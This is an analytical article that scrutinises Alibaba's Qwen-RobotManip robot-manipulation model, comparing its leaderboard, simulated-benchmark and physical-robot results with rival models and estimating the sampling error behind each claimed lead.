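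DM0's weakness on this robot is also part of the reason. It scored 19.1% on ALOHA, below the 22.7% of the volunteers' π0.5, although it did far better than π0.5 on the other three robots. Two-armed work does not seem unusually hard in itself. Across the first five models that Yakefu and colleagues tested, tasks that needed both arms averaged a 20% success rate, against 22% for all tasks. Tasks with soft materials averaged 8%, and tasks in which the robot had to remember what it had already done averaged 5%.

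Results on individual tasks vary much more than the totals suggest. Qwen-RobotManip beat DM0 on 16 tasks, lost on seven, and tied on the other seven.

| Task | Robot | Qwen-RobotManip (success / process) | DM0 (success / process) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a pencil case | ALOHA | 90% / 95 | 20% / 40 |
| Arrange paper cups | ARX5 | 70% / 83 | 10% / 54 |
| Sort electronic products | ARX5 | 50% / 60.4 | 0% / 18.4 |
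| Pour fries onto a plate | ALOHA | 30% / 56 | 0% / 6 |
| Put a can opener in a drawer | ALOHA | 0% / 0 | 10% / 10 |
| Press three buttons in order | Franka | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| Stack two coloured blocks | UR5 | 70% / 84.5 | 100% / 100 |
| Open a drawer | ARX5 | 0% / 47 | 90% / 95 |

The largest gap on any task is in opening the drawer, where DM0 did better. Reaching the drawer and turning the gripper to the handle together earn five points per attempt, or 50 over ten attempts. Qwen-RobotManip's process score of 47 suggests that it usually got as far as the handle but never pulled the drawer open. The volunteers' π0.5 opened it in half of its attempts.

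The Qwen team presents pouring the fries as one of its main examples of a breakthrough. The robot has to steady the box with one arm, open it with the other, pick it up and pour. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 30% of attempts, which is impressive for a model that also learned ten other ALOHA tasks, and no other model in the generalist comparison managed it. However, the older π0 had already succeeded in 40% of attempts on the specialist track, after the organisers trained it on that task alone.

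The Qwen team also picks out six difficult tasks on which its model, Qwen-RobotManip, averaged 36.7%, against 5% for earlier generalist models. Qwen-RobotManip did better than DM0 on all six. On the seven tasks where DM0 did better, DM0 averaged 74% and Qwen-RobotManip 41%. Averages over tasks chosen this way are weak evidence of which model is better overall.

The Qwen team also counts the model's frequent retries after a failure as a strength. While sorting electronic products, the model dropped an item twice and placed it on the third try. DM0 also tried three times in the same task but never got a secure grip. The team says it saw retries across many kinds of movement but found them hard to measure. RoboChallenge's process score takes off half a point for each retry, so it slightly understates the performance of a model that eventually succeeds this way.

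### Could the lead be luck?

The sampling error of a difference combines the errors of both success rates:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 300 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 300) = 0.040

The eight-point lead has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true lead could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

This calculation treats all 300 attempts as equally uncertain, but Qwen-RobotManip succeeded every time on four tasks and never on eight, so its results vary less by chance than they would with a 45% success rate on every task. Applying the formula to each task separately and combining the results gives a sampling error of about 2.6 points. That is probably a little too low, because the formula assigns no error to a task with ten successes or ten failures. Even so, luck between attempts is unlikely to explain the lead on these 30 tasks.

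A buyer or researcher is more likely to care about how the models would do on other tasks, and 30 tasks is a small sample for judging that. The gap between the models varies by task from 70 points in Qwen-RobotManip's favour to 90 points in DM0's, which gives the average gap a standard error of 5.8 points. On a different set of 30 similar tasks, the lead could easily disappear or reverse. The ALOHA result is firmer, since the 22.7-point gap there is almost four times its sampling error.

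None of these figures accounts for changes in conditions between test sessions. Dexmal had published its DM0 results by February 2026, four months before Alibaba announced its own. Yakefu and colleagues warn that factors such as the time of day can affect a whole session at once, and more attempts in the same session would not correct for that.

### Lira, Atlas and the specialist scores

李, in *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip, named "Lira" and "Atlas", took the top two places in the multi-task ranking. The Qwen team's table includes only Lira, followed by DM0. If both accounts are right, Atlas scored between 37% and 45%, and DM0 was third. Neither account explains how Lira and Atlas differ.

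Entering two versions gives a company two chances at a lucky result. If both versions had the same true success rate, the higher of the two scores would on average exceed that rate by a little more than half a standard error. With 300 attempts per version, that is about 1.6 points, too little to explain the lead over DM0.

On the specialist track, two of the entries in the table scored higher than Alibaba's 45%:

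| Specialist entry | Who fine-tuned it | Success rate | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM0 | Dexmal | 62.00% | Not given |
| Spirit v1.5 | Spirit AI | 50.33% | 66.09 |
| π0.5 | RoboChallenge's organisers | 42.67% | 61.84 |
| π0 | RoboChallenge's organisers | 28.33% | 46.41 |
| CogACT | College volunteers | 11.67% | 21.83 |

China Daily (2026) reported Spirit v1.5's first place in January without naming the track. The score must belong to the specialist track, because 45% was enough for first place on the generalist track five months later. The table leaves out any specialist entries that arrived between February and June, so the best specialist score was at least 62% when Alibaba announced its win.

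Alibaba's claim to first place therefore holds only for the generalist track. Qwen-RobotManip also slightly outscored the specialist version of π0.5, using at most four models against up to 30. The 2.3-point margin is well within sampling error, but matching a specialist model is notable because DM0 and π0.5 each scored about 25 points lower on the generalist track than on the specialist track. The technical report includes no specialist score for Qwen-RobotManip, so its own drop is unknown.

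### Later standings and a newer set of tasks

连线Insight wrote on 31 July 2026 that first place on Table30 had changed hands four times in half a year. By 16 November, according to 智东西, the highest success rate had risen from a little over 40% to nearly 70% in the year since the contest opened. The starting figure matches π0.5's specialist score, so the 70% probably belongs to a specialist entry too. It does not show whether Qwen-RobotManip still led the generalist track.

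RoboChallenge had also moved on to new tasks before Alibaba announced its result. The organisers prepared 20 basic and ten bonus tasks for a competition at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. According to GigaAI's *RoboChallenge Track Guide*, scored entries had to use one model for all of a robot's basic tasks or all of its bonus tasks, and staff ran the tasks in an unannounced order. The software settings list ALOHA, ARX5, UR5 and a robot called W1, but not Franka.

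A basic task counted four times as much as a bonus task. Each team could run 100 basic-task tests, enough to go through all 20 tasks five times, and the ranking used the team's best result for each robot. Using the best result favours teams that use their full allowance. If a team tested an unchanged model five times, its best result would average about 1.2 standard errors above its true success rate.

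Xiaomi won with an anonymous entry called "my16". Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* (2026) reported on 5 June that the entry had a success rate of 40.89% and was the only one above 40%. This rate is not comparable with Qwen-RobotManip's 45%, because the tasks, the weighting and at least one of the robots were different. The Qwen team's technical report gives a score only for the older tasks.

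By November, some people in Chinese robotics had become sceptical of leaderboards in general. *客户不买单，具身智能的“第一”还值几个钱？* (邱, 2026) quotes Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as saying that a ranking's credibility depends on its independence and fairness. Wang added that winning a test does not show that a robot will work reliably in a real setting. The academy has a competing evaluation, REAL, which also considers deployment costs.

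## Simulated manipulation tests

On RoboChallenge, each model made 300 attempts. In simulation, a model can make 10,000, so chance explains much less of the difference between two scores. It is still uncertain how informative the tasks are and whether the rival models were prepared as carefully as Alibaba's own. The Qwen team tested Qwen-RobotManip on two standard benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and on four harder ones that it considers better measures of quality.

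### LIBERO and RoboTwin

In LIBERO, one simulated arm moves objects on a table. Laboratories normally report four suites of ten tasks. *CogACT2* (2026), a paper on another VLA, describes the suites as covering object positions, object identities, goals, and tasks with many steps. A model makes 50 attempts at each task, 2,000 in total.

*RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) describes the current version of RoboTwin, which has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot and a library of 731 objects. The tasks include stacking blocks and passing an object from one arm to the other. Easy mode keeps the scene plain, and Hard mode varies the background, lighting, clutter and table height. *Beyond Relative Geometry* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a model attempts each task 100 times in each mode.

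| Model | RoboTwin Hard | RoboTwin Easy | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 94.0% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 92.5% | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| Being-H0.7 | 89.6% | 90.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | 88.4% | 88.7% | 98.2% |
| StarVLA | 87.3% | 85.7% | 98.0% |
| Abot-M0 | 85.1% | 86.1% | 98.6% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.7% | 97.6% |
| π0 | 58.4% | 65.9% | 94.4% |

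Being-H0.7 learned from first-person human video. StarVLA is an open-source model with no large-scale training on robot data.

A model that scores 99.2% on LIBERO fails 16 of the 2,000 attempts, while π0.5, at 97.6%, fails 48. The gap is about four times its sampling error, so π0.5 is probably slightly worse at these tasks, but LIBERO leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. RoboTwin leaves a little more, and the Context variant leads Being-H0.7 on it by 3.5 points in Easy mode and 4.4 in Hard mode.

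### The argument against standard tests

The Qwen team argues that a model can do well on standard tests by memorising them, and bases this largely on the LIBERO and RoboTwin scores. StarVLA and the version of Qwen-RobotManip without large-scale robot training both beat π0.5, which had that training, in every column of the table. Both started from models already trained on images and text, but if a model without large-scale robot training can beat one that had it, the scores are a poor measure of what that training achieved.

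RoboTwin's Hard mode is usually not an out-of-distribution test, because models commonly train on altered scenes as well as plain ones (*RynnVLA-Latent*, 2026). The choice of training scenes can greatly affect scores. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who made the benchmark EBench, list Fast-WAM at 91.8% in Hard mode. In *Acting in Meters* (2026), Fast-WAM adjusted a bottle in 99 of 100 plain scenes and in none of 100 altered ones, probably because this version had trained only on plain scenes.

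*REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence, comparing one model trained with and without robot data. Robot pretraining added 1.0 point on LIBERO, 2.9 and 0.8 points in RoboTwin's two modes, and 13.8 points on a version of RoboTwin with unfamiliar scenes. The Qwen team describes the same pattern with a different model.

*EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It reports that a version of π0 without robot pretraining scored 95.7% on LIBERO, against 94.1% for the pretrained π0. But the version without robot pretraining was built on a newer image-and-language model, so pretraining is not the only difference between them. The paper's RoboTwin figures for π0 and π0.5 also match those in Alibaba's table, so the two papers partly rely on the same data.

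Other work shows that skills learned on LIBERO can be fragile. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports tests of a LIBERO-tuned version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Its success rate fell from 63% to 29% as the camera moved further from its usual position, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors in the reported gripper position grew. Another variant, LIBERO-Pro, changes the target object or the goal to test whether a model follows instructions or repeats a memorised movement.

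The Qwen team overstates its case when it writes that the pretrained prior (what a model brings from earlier training) adds "negligible transferable value" in tests like these. Its own pretraining cut the failure rate from 11.3% to 6.6% in RoboTwin's Easy mode and halved it on LIBERO. The standard tests can therefore show the benefit of pretraining when nothing else about the model changes. They are much less useful for comparing models from different laboratories, because differences in design and fine-tuning can easily outweigh a gain of that size.

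The team also says that StarVLA "collapses" from 85.7% on ordinary RoboTwin to 10.6% in unfamiliar scenes, but those two results come from different training data. A StarVLA trained only on plain scenes scored 58.1% in plain scenes, so the change of scene accounts for a smaller collapse, from 58.1% to 10.6%.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's 40 tasks but disturbs them in seven ways: moving the camera, changing the robot's starting pose, rewording the instruction, changing the lighting, changing the background, adding image noise, or rearranging the objects. Models train on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then get one attempt at each of 10,030 disturbed cases. According to *See What Matters* (2026), *LIBERO-Plus* sorts these cases into five difficulty levels by how many of four leading models solved each one.

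| Model | Total | Robot pose | Camera | Language | Layout | Noise | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | 74.1 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 88.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Abot-M0 | 80.5 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 91.6 | 96.2 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 82.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 88.9 | 96.5 |
| π0.5 | 84.4 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 94.1 | 96.2 |
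| Being-H0.7 | 84.8 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen without robot pretraining | 78.3 | 44.9 | 70.4 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 84.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 89.0 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 91.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.6 |

With this many attempts, the sampling error of each total is below half a point, so luck does not explain the Context variant's 6.6-point lead over Being-H0.7. The lead may be slightly understated, because Being-H0.7's total is the plain average of its seven columns, while every other total in the table is lower than its plain average, as happens when the harder disturbances have more cases. If its total were weighted like the others, Being-H0.7 would score about 84, just below π0.5.

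Nearly all the models cope with changes in lighting. They differ most when the camera or the robot starts in an unfamiliar position. Robot pretraining also helped Qwen-RobotManip most in these two conditions, raising its score from 44.9% to 75.5% when the robot's starting position was unfamiliar.

StarVLA scored 88.5% on reworded instructions, ahead of Qwen-RobotManip's 85.6%. Robot pretraining had lowered Qwen's score from 88.1%, which suggests that learning movements weakened its ability to understand language. Mixing image-and-text data into the fine-tuning as well raised the language score from 86.9% to 93.9%, but the team left that step out of the main results to keep the comparison with rivals fair.

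The base model's total is 90.1% in the same experiment but 89.0% in the main table. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* does not explain the difference. If the two figures come from separate fine-tuning runs, a one-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Fine-tuning can matter more than robot pretraining. The model built by Marrie and colleagues scored 86.1% on LIBERO-Plus without any robot pretraining, higher than π0.5 and Being-H0.7, which both had it. This was partly because they varied the data during training by altering the images' colours, cropping the images and sometimes hiding a camera. Leaving out either the image changes or the hidden cameras lowered the score by more than 20 points on the cases with a moved camera. A high LIBERO-Plus score therefore does not prove that a model's pretraining was good, but Qwen's model scored 10.7 points higher than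 its own version without pretraining, which is good evidence that its pretraining helped.

### RoboTwin-Clean2Rand

In Clean2Rand, models train only on RoboTwin's plain scenes. The columns show success under different test conditions: Easy uses plain scenes, Hard alters all four features, and each of the others alters one. Qwen-RobotManip has separate rows for joint and end-effector control.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Clutter | Height | Background | Light |
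|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | 58.1 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 48.4 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 43.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Abot-M0 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 68.8 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 47.9 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen without robot pretraining | 71.6 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joint | 73.2 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector | 74.0 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 70.1 |
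| Context, joint | 84.7 | 69.4 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| Context, end-effector | 85.0 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

This table is the clearest support for Alibaba's argument. In plain scenes, π0.5 and Qwen-RobotManip with and without robot pretraining all score between 71% and 74%. With everything altered, π0.5 scores 47.9%, while Qwen-RobotManip scores 62.6% with robot pretraining and 22.6% without it. Clutter causes most of the drop for the version without pretraining, which falls from 71.6% to 24.6% when stray objects are added.

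The team's experiment with different amounts of training data supports the same conclusion. More robot data steadily raised success in the Hard setting, while success in the Easy setting showed no clear trend.

The base model leads π0.5 by 14.7 points when the scene changes are combined, but its advantage is much smaller when only one feature changes. Under joint control, it leads by 3.4 points in clutter and trails by 0.8 in altered lighting. The Context variant, by contrast, already leads π0.5 by 11.6 points in plain scenes, which is about half of its 21.5-point lead in the Hard setting.

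GR00T N1.7's Hard score of 20.7% should be interpreted cautiously for a related reason. Nvidia's model scored only 43.6% in plain scenes, well below StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot training. Either N1.7 is a bad fit for these tasks or it was fine-tuned poorly, so its Hard score reflects more than a weakness in unfamiliar scenes.

### RoboCasa365

*RoboCasa365* (2026) presents 365 everyday kitchen tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with more than 600 hours of human demonstrations. Models learn from the human demonstrations of 300 tasks and control a Franka arm on a mobile base. The test covers 50 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, according to *DeepInsight II* (2026). Eighteen are atomic tasks, which need a single skill, and 32 are composite tasks, which have several steps. Half of the composite tasks also appear in training.

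| Model | Total | Atomic | Composite-Seen | Composite-Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 15.0% | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 21.9% | 51.1% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 23.9% | 50.7% | 14.8% | 2.7% |
| RLDX-1 | 33.2% | 63.0% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 35.9% | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 33.8% | 63.9% | 22.6% | 11.2% |

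Qwen-RobotManip's total is 2.7 points higher than RLDX-1's, another VLA pretrained partly on its maker's own data. That is about twice the sampling error of the difference, so the lead is probably real but small. RLDX-1 is clearly better on composite tasks from training, at 27.5% against 20.1%, but on new composite tasks Qwen-RobotManip succeeded about 119 times in 800 attempts and RLDX-1 about 43 times. This is one of the strongest results in Alibaba's report, because the robot had to combine skills in sequences it had never been shown, though it still failed in roughly six of every seven attempts.

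Alibaba counts RoboCasa365 as an out-of-distribution benchmark. Marrie and colleagues count only its Composite-Unseen part as out-of-distribution, which seems more accurate, since 34 of the 50 test tasks also appear in training.

Alibaba later lost its lead. In October 2026, Marrie and colleagues reported 38.4% for their own model, which is about half the size of Qwen-RobotManip and was trained only on public data. They also listed RLDX-1 at 36.0%, level with Qwen. On new composite tasks, their model scored 14.1%, slightly below Qwen's 14.9%. They describe the comparison with these larger models as a reference, not a like-for-like test, because the training conditions differ.

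### EBench

EBench has ten tasks of fetching and placing objects, nine longer, multi-stage tasks, and seven precise tabletop tasks such as inserting a peg or meshing gears. One model must do all 26. Gao and colleagues supply 6,600 demonstrations totaling 91.4 hours. People steered the robot to produce the tabletop demonstrations, and planning software generated the rest.

| Model | Tabletop | Fetch and place | Long tasks | Overall success | Overall process score |
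|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 23.6% | 37 |
| X-VLA | 8.6% | 50.0% | 6.2% | 23.7% | 36 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 4.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% | 23.9% | 36 |
| π0.5 | 12.9% | 45.0% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 41 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 50.0% | 56.5% | 29.9% | 45.6% | 60 |
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 49.3% | 55.0% | 26.6% | 43.6% | 59 |

More than half of Qwen-RobotManip's 18.5-point lead over π0.5 comes from the seven tabletop tasks. Precision remains a weakness. On the Hugging Face page for *EBench* (2026), the paper's submitter confirms that the model ranks first but gives its success rate on tasks that need accuracy finer than a centimetre as 18.8%. Gao and colleagues report 13.8% for π0 on such tasks, about five points lower.

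EBench also tests models with new backgrounds, new objects, reworded instructions and all three together. Qwen-RobotManip scored between 44.5% and 46.8% in all four conditions. In Alibaba's comparison, π0.5 fell from 34.6% with new backgrounds to 23.3% with all three changes.

EBench differs less from the models' training data than Clean2Rand does. The training demonstrations already vary backgrounds, objects and wording, and the test uses different examples of each. In the EBench team's own runs, π0.5 succeeded in 32.1% of familiar cases and 29.5% of test cases. Low EBench scores therefore come mostly from hard tasks, and much less from unfamiliar surroundings.

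The size of Alibaba's lead depends on which π0.5 score one accepts. Alibaba's table lists 27.1%. Gao and colleagues give 29.5%, an average of three runs, in their main results. Later in the same paper, when comparing models with and without pretraining, they give 41.0% for the pretrained π0.5 on the same test, and they do not reconcile the two figures. Only 510 of EBench's 794 cases count towards the test score, so the sampling error of a single result is about 2.2 points. Against 41.0%, Qwen-RobotManip's lead would be 4.6 points, about one and a half times the sampling error of the difference. Most of the 18.5-point gap in Alibaba's table would then be due to how π0.5 was prepared.

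That pretraining comparison is also relevant to Alibaba's wider argument. Robot pretraining raised the EBench scores of π0, π0.5 and X-VLA by 9.6, 25.1 and 9.0 points, far more than it raised their scores on the standard tests. EBench's developers have a reason to highlight this difference, but they compare each model with a copy of itself without robot pretraining, which avoids the mismatch in their LIBERO figures.

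### Scores for one fixed variant

Alibaba's headline score on each test comes from whichever of the two variants did better, but a user has to choose one. The table shows each variant's score on every test and the difference between that score and the best rival's in Alibaba's tables. The Clean2Rand scores are for joint control.

| Test | Best rival | Base model | Context variant |
|---|---|---|---|
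| LIBERO | 99.2 (Being-H0.7) | 99.1 (−0.1) | 99.2 (level) |
| RoboTwin Easy | 90.2 (Being-H0.7) | 93.4 (+3.2) | 93.7 (+3.5) |
| RoboTwin Hard | 89.6 (Being-H0.7) | 92.5 (+2.9) | 94.0 (+4.4) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 84.8 (Being-H0.7) | 89.0 (+4.2) | 91.4 (+6.6) |
| Clean2Rand Hard | 47.9 (π0.5) | 62.6 (+14.7) | 69.4 (+21.5) |
| RoboCasa365 | 33.2 (RLDX-1) | 35.9 (+2.7) | 33.8 (+0.6) |
| EBench | 27.1 (π0.5) | 45.6 (+18.5) | 43.6 (+16.5) |

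Either variant alone would rank first on all four harder tests, but choosing the better one each time enlarged some of Alibaba's leads. With the Context variant, the lead on RoboCasa365 shrinks to less than half its sampling error, which is effectively a tie. Even a single variant's results come from different models, because the team fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark.

It is unclear why the Context variant gains so much on Clean2Rand but loses on RoboCasa365. Marrie and colleagues gave their own model a short memory and found a simpler benefit than learning how a particular robot behaves. On plain RoboTwin scenes, memory reduced the share of attempts in which the robot's arm swung back and forth between two poses from 18.6% to 4.1%. It also raised their score on RoboCasa365 from 33.0% to 38.4%. Memory therefore need not hurt performance on kitchen tasks, and the Context variant's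 loss may come from how Qwen-RobotManip uses it.

### Where the rival scores came from

The Qwen team names the paper behind each rival model but does not say whether it copied the score or ran the model itself. This matters because a copied score may come from a test run under different conditions, while a laboratory that runs its competitors' models has little incentive to tune them as carefully as its own. Other evidence shows where some of the scores came from.

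| Test | Nvidia models listed | Likely source of the rival scores |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO and RoboTwin | None | Copied for π0 and π0.5 in RoboTwin's Hard mode; otherwise unclear |
| LIBERO-Plus | Cosmos-Policy | Copied for Being-H0.7; otherwise unclear |
| Clean2Rand | GR00T N1.7 | Alibaba's own runs |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5 and N1.6 | Unclear |
| EBench | None | Copied from the benchmark's makers |

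Gao and colleagues attribute the same RoboTwin Hard-mode figures for π0 and π0.5 to earlier publications. Being-H0.7's LIBERO-Plus total is averaged in an odd way, which suggests that Alibaba took it from elsewhere. Marrie and colleagues credit the Clean2Rand procedure to the Qwen team, so older papers are unlikely to contain matching results. *DeepInsight II* took its reference scores from RoboCasa365's official leaderboard, and Alibaba may have done the same.

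The four rivals in Alibaba's EBench table are the four reference models supplied with the benchmark, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *EBench* (2026), the project's code page. Alibaba probably took their scores from an early version of the leaderboard. The laboratory's online platform scores new entries on test cases held back from training, so Qwen-RobotManip's 45.6% is more trustworthy than a score Alibaba measured alone would be. The Qwen team thanks Yao Mu, a co-author of both RoboTwin and EBench, for supporting its work, but on both benchmarks software decides whether an attempt succeeds.

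The comparison with Nvidia's models also has a gap. The Qwen team writes that its model outperforms GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 "across all OOD evaluation axes", meaning every kind of out-of-distribution test. π0.5 appears in all four of the harder tests described here, but GR00T N1.7, the newest of the Nvidia versions listed, appears only in Clean2Rand, where its fine-tuning is in doubt. On RoboCasa365, the team compared its model with two older GR00T versions, and the newer of those, N1.6, scored two points lower than N1.5.

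## Tests that Alibaba designed or ran itself

The Qwen team wrote two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE, and set up 20 tasks on physical robots. Outside researchers wrote the tasks in all the simulated benchmarks described so far. The Qwen team also ran the rival models and counted the successes. These tests produced some of Alibaba's largest margins, including the threefold improvement in the press release.

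### RoboTwin-IF

In an ordinary RoboTwin task, the objects on the table usually show what the robot has to do, so a model can learn to choose its movements from the scene and ignore the instruction. RoboTwin-IF (for "instruction following") prevents this by using scenes in which several actions are possible. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, every model trains only on RoboTwin's plain scenes, and the test instructions use sentence patterns that the team kept out of the training data.

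In one of the five task groups, Operate-Stapler, the table holds a stapler, a coloured pad and one or two other objects. The instruction is either to press the stapler or to move it onto the pad. The pad is present in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the picture alone which action the user wants. If the two instructions came up equally often, a model that ignored the wording and always pressed the stapler would succeed in at most half of its attempts. StarVLA, the open-source model without large-scale robot training, scored 49%. That is consistent with ignoring the instruction, but a model that understood it and failed to carry out the action half the time would score about the same.

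In the other groups, the robot has to lift a named object from among four, put one object beside or on top of another, open a drawer with one arm and put a microphone in it with the other, or choose between ringing a bell, pressing a stapler and picking something up.

| Task group | GR00T N1.7 | StarVLA | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen-RobotManip-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift named object | 20% | 11% | 44% | 79% | 77% |
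| Place relative to another | 17% | 13% | 20% | 57% | 71% |
| Microphone in drawer | 0% | 0% | 15% | 42% | 33% |
| Stapler | 14% | 49% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Bell, stapler or object | 32% | 74% | 66% | 93% | 90% |
| Published average | 16.6% | 29.4% | 49.6% | 72.2% | 72.0% |

The published average for π0.5 doesn't match its five scores, which average 47.4%. The other four averages are correct. If the individual scores are right, Qwen-RobotManip leads π0.5 by 24.8 points, not the 22.6 that Alibaba reports, so the error slightly favors π0.5.

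The Qwen team doesn't state the number of attempts, but the whole-number percentages suggest 100 per group. If so, π0.5's two-point lead on the stapler tasks would be half its sampling error, effectively a tie. Qwen-RobotManip's overall lead would be more than eight times its sampling error.

RoboTwin-IF counts a task as failed whether the robot chooses the wrong action or carries out the right one badly. When the Qwen team replaced the model's camera-frame movements with another format, its score dropped from 71.6% to 35.0%. The new format changed how the model expresses movements, not how it processes words, so a good part of the score probably reflects motor skill.

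*ManipScope* (2026), an outside benchmark on RoboTwin tasks, separates failures with the wrong object from failures with the right one. In eleven scenes that required picking the right object, π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of 1,100 attempts. Nearly half of its failures involved only a wrong object, and 7% involved only the right one. Choosing the wrong object is therefore a real weakness of π0.5 and worth testing for, as RoboTwin-IF does. StarVLA, also tested in the study, completed 86% of 100 attempts at ten related RoboTwin tasks when given its training instructions, but only 26.5% of attempts in the scenes that required a choice.

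Scores on RoboTwin-IF also depend on when fine-tuning stops. The Qwen team found that its model did well at first, then got worse as fine-tuning on RoboTwin's plain scenes continued. The decline was much smaller when image-and-text examples made up a tenth of the training mixture. Adding demonstrations from other simulators and similar real robots stopped the decline, and the score reached 75.8%. The team didn't use this recipe in the main comparison. However, it doesn't explain how it chose the stopping point for either its own model or π0.5, and a bad choice could lower a rival's score by several points.

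### RoboTwin-XE

RoboTwin-XE tests whether a model trained on one robot can control another. Models learn from plain RoboTwin scenes with a two-armed AgileX robot, then control three other arms: an ARX-X5, a UR5 and a Franka Panda. The test also uses RoboTwin's Hard scenes, so the surroundings change along with the robot. The cameras stay in the same places, and each new arm starts with its gripper where the AgileX gripper would have been. The arms differ in appearance, joints and reach.

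The team tested each model in two ways, with outputs that set joint angles and with outputs that move the end-effector.

| Robot | π0.5, joint | π0.5, end-effector | Qwen-RobotManip, joint | Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 24.6% | 11.5% | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| UR5 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Franka | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Average | 9.2% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 23.9% |

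Alibaba's multiple compares the two end-effector columns:

23.9 / 7.5 = 3.2

That holds the control method constant, but π0.5 did better overall with joint control. Comparing each model's better setting gives

23.9 / 9.2 = 2.6

Alibaba Cloud describes the result as "3× next best", which is true only if π0.5's better setting is excluded. If users could choose the better method for each robot, π0.5 would average 11.9%, and the multiple would fall to 2.0. The lead is clear in every case, but π0.5 is the only rival in the comparison.

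Some of the lead existed before the switch to a new robot. On the original AgileX robot in the same Hard scenes, Qwen-RobotManip scored 60.8% under end-effector control, against 47.9% for π0.5. After the switch, Qwen-RobotManip kept 39% of its score on average and π0.5 kept 19% with its better method, so by this measure Qwen-RobotManip is about twice as good at transferring a skill to a new arm.

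The multiples also make the absolute results look better than they are. Even with its best method, Qwen-RobotManip failed in about three of every four attempts, and 60% of its successes were on the ARX arm, which resembles the training robot. On the Franka, it succeeded about once in 17 attempts, which the Qwen team attributes to that arm's seventh joint and longer reach.

The three robots that the team calls "unseen" were absent only from the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data includes recordings of Franka, UR and ARX robots, with about 500 hours of Franka demonstrations from the DROID collection alone. This makes the poor Franka result more striking.

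Moving the end-effector in the camera's frame clearly helped Qwen-RobotManip, particularly on the UR5, where its score rose from 4.1% to 22.8%. But a simulator provides exact camera positions, so this test doesn't show how much errors in measuring them would reduce the gain.

### Trials on physical robots

The largest trial used a CobotMagic, a two-armed ALOHA-type robot made by AgileX. The Qwen team recorded 22.9 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on them. It then tested Qwen-RobotManip, π0.5 and StarVLA on seven familiar tasks, with five attempts at each.

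| Familiar task | StarVLA | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 0/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Stack three bowls | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Put a toy melon in a bowl | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Fold a towel | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Put a block in a drawer | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Insert a disc into a slot | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| Stack three blocks | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Total | 7/35 | 15/35 | 31/35 |

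Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 88.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 42.9%. The sampling error of the difference is

√(0.886 × 0.114 / 35 + 0.429 × 0.571 / 35) = 0.099

or 9.9 percentage points. The gap of 45.7 points is more than four times as large, so luck between attempts doesn't explain it.

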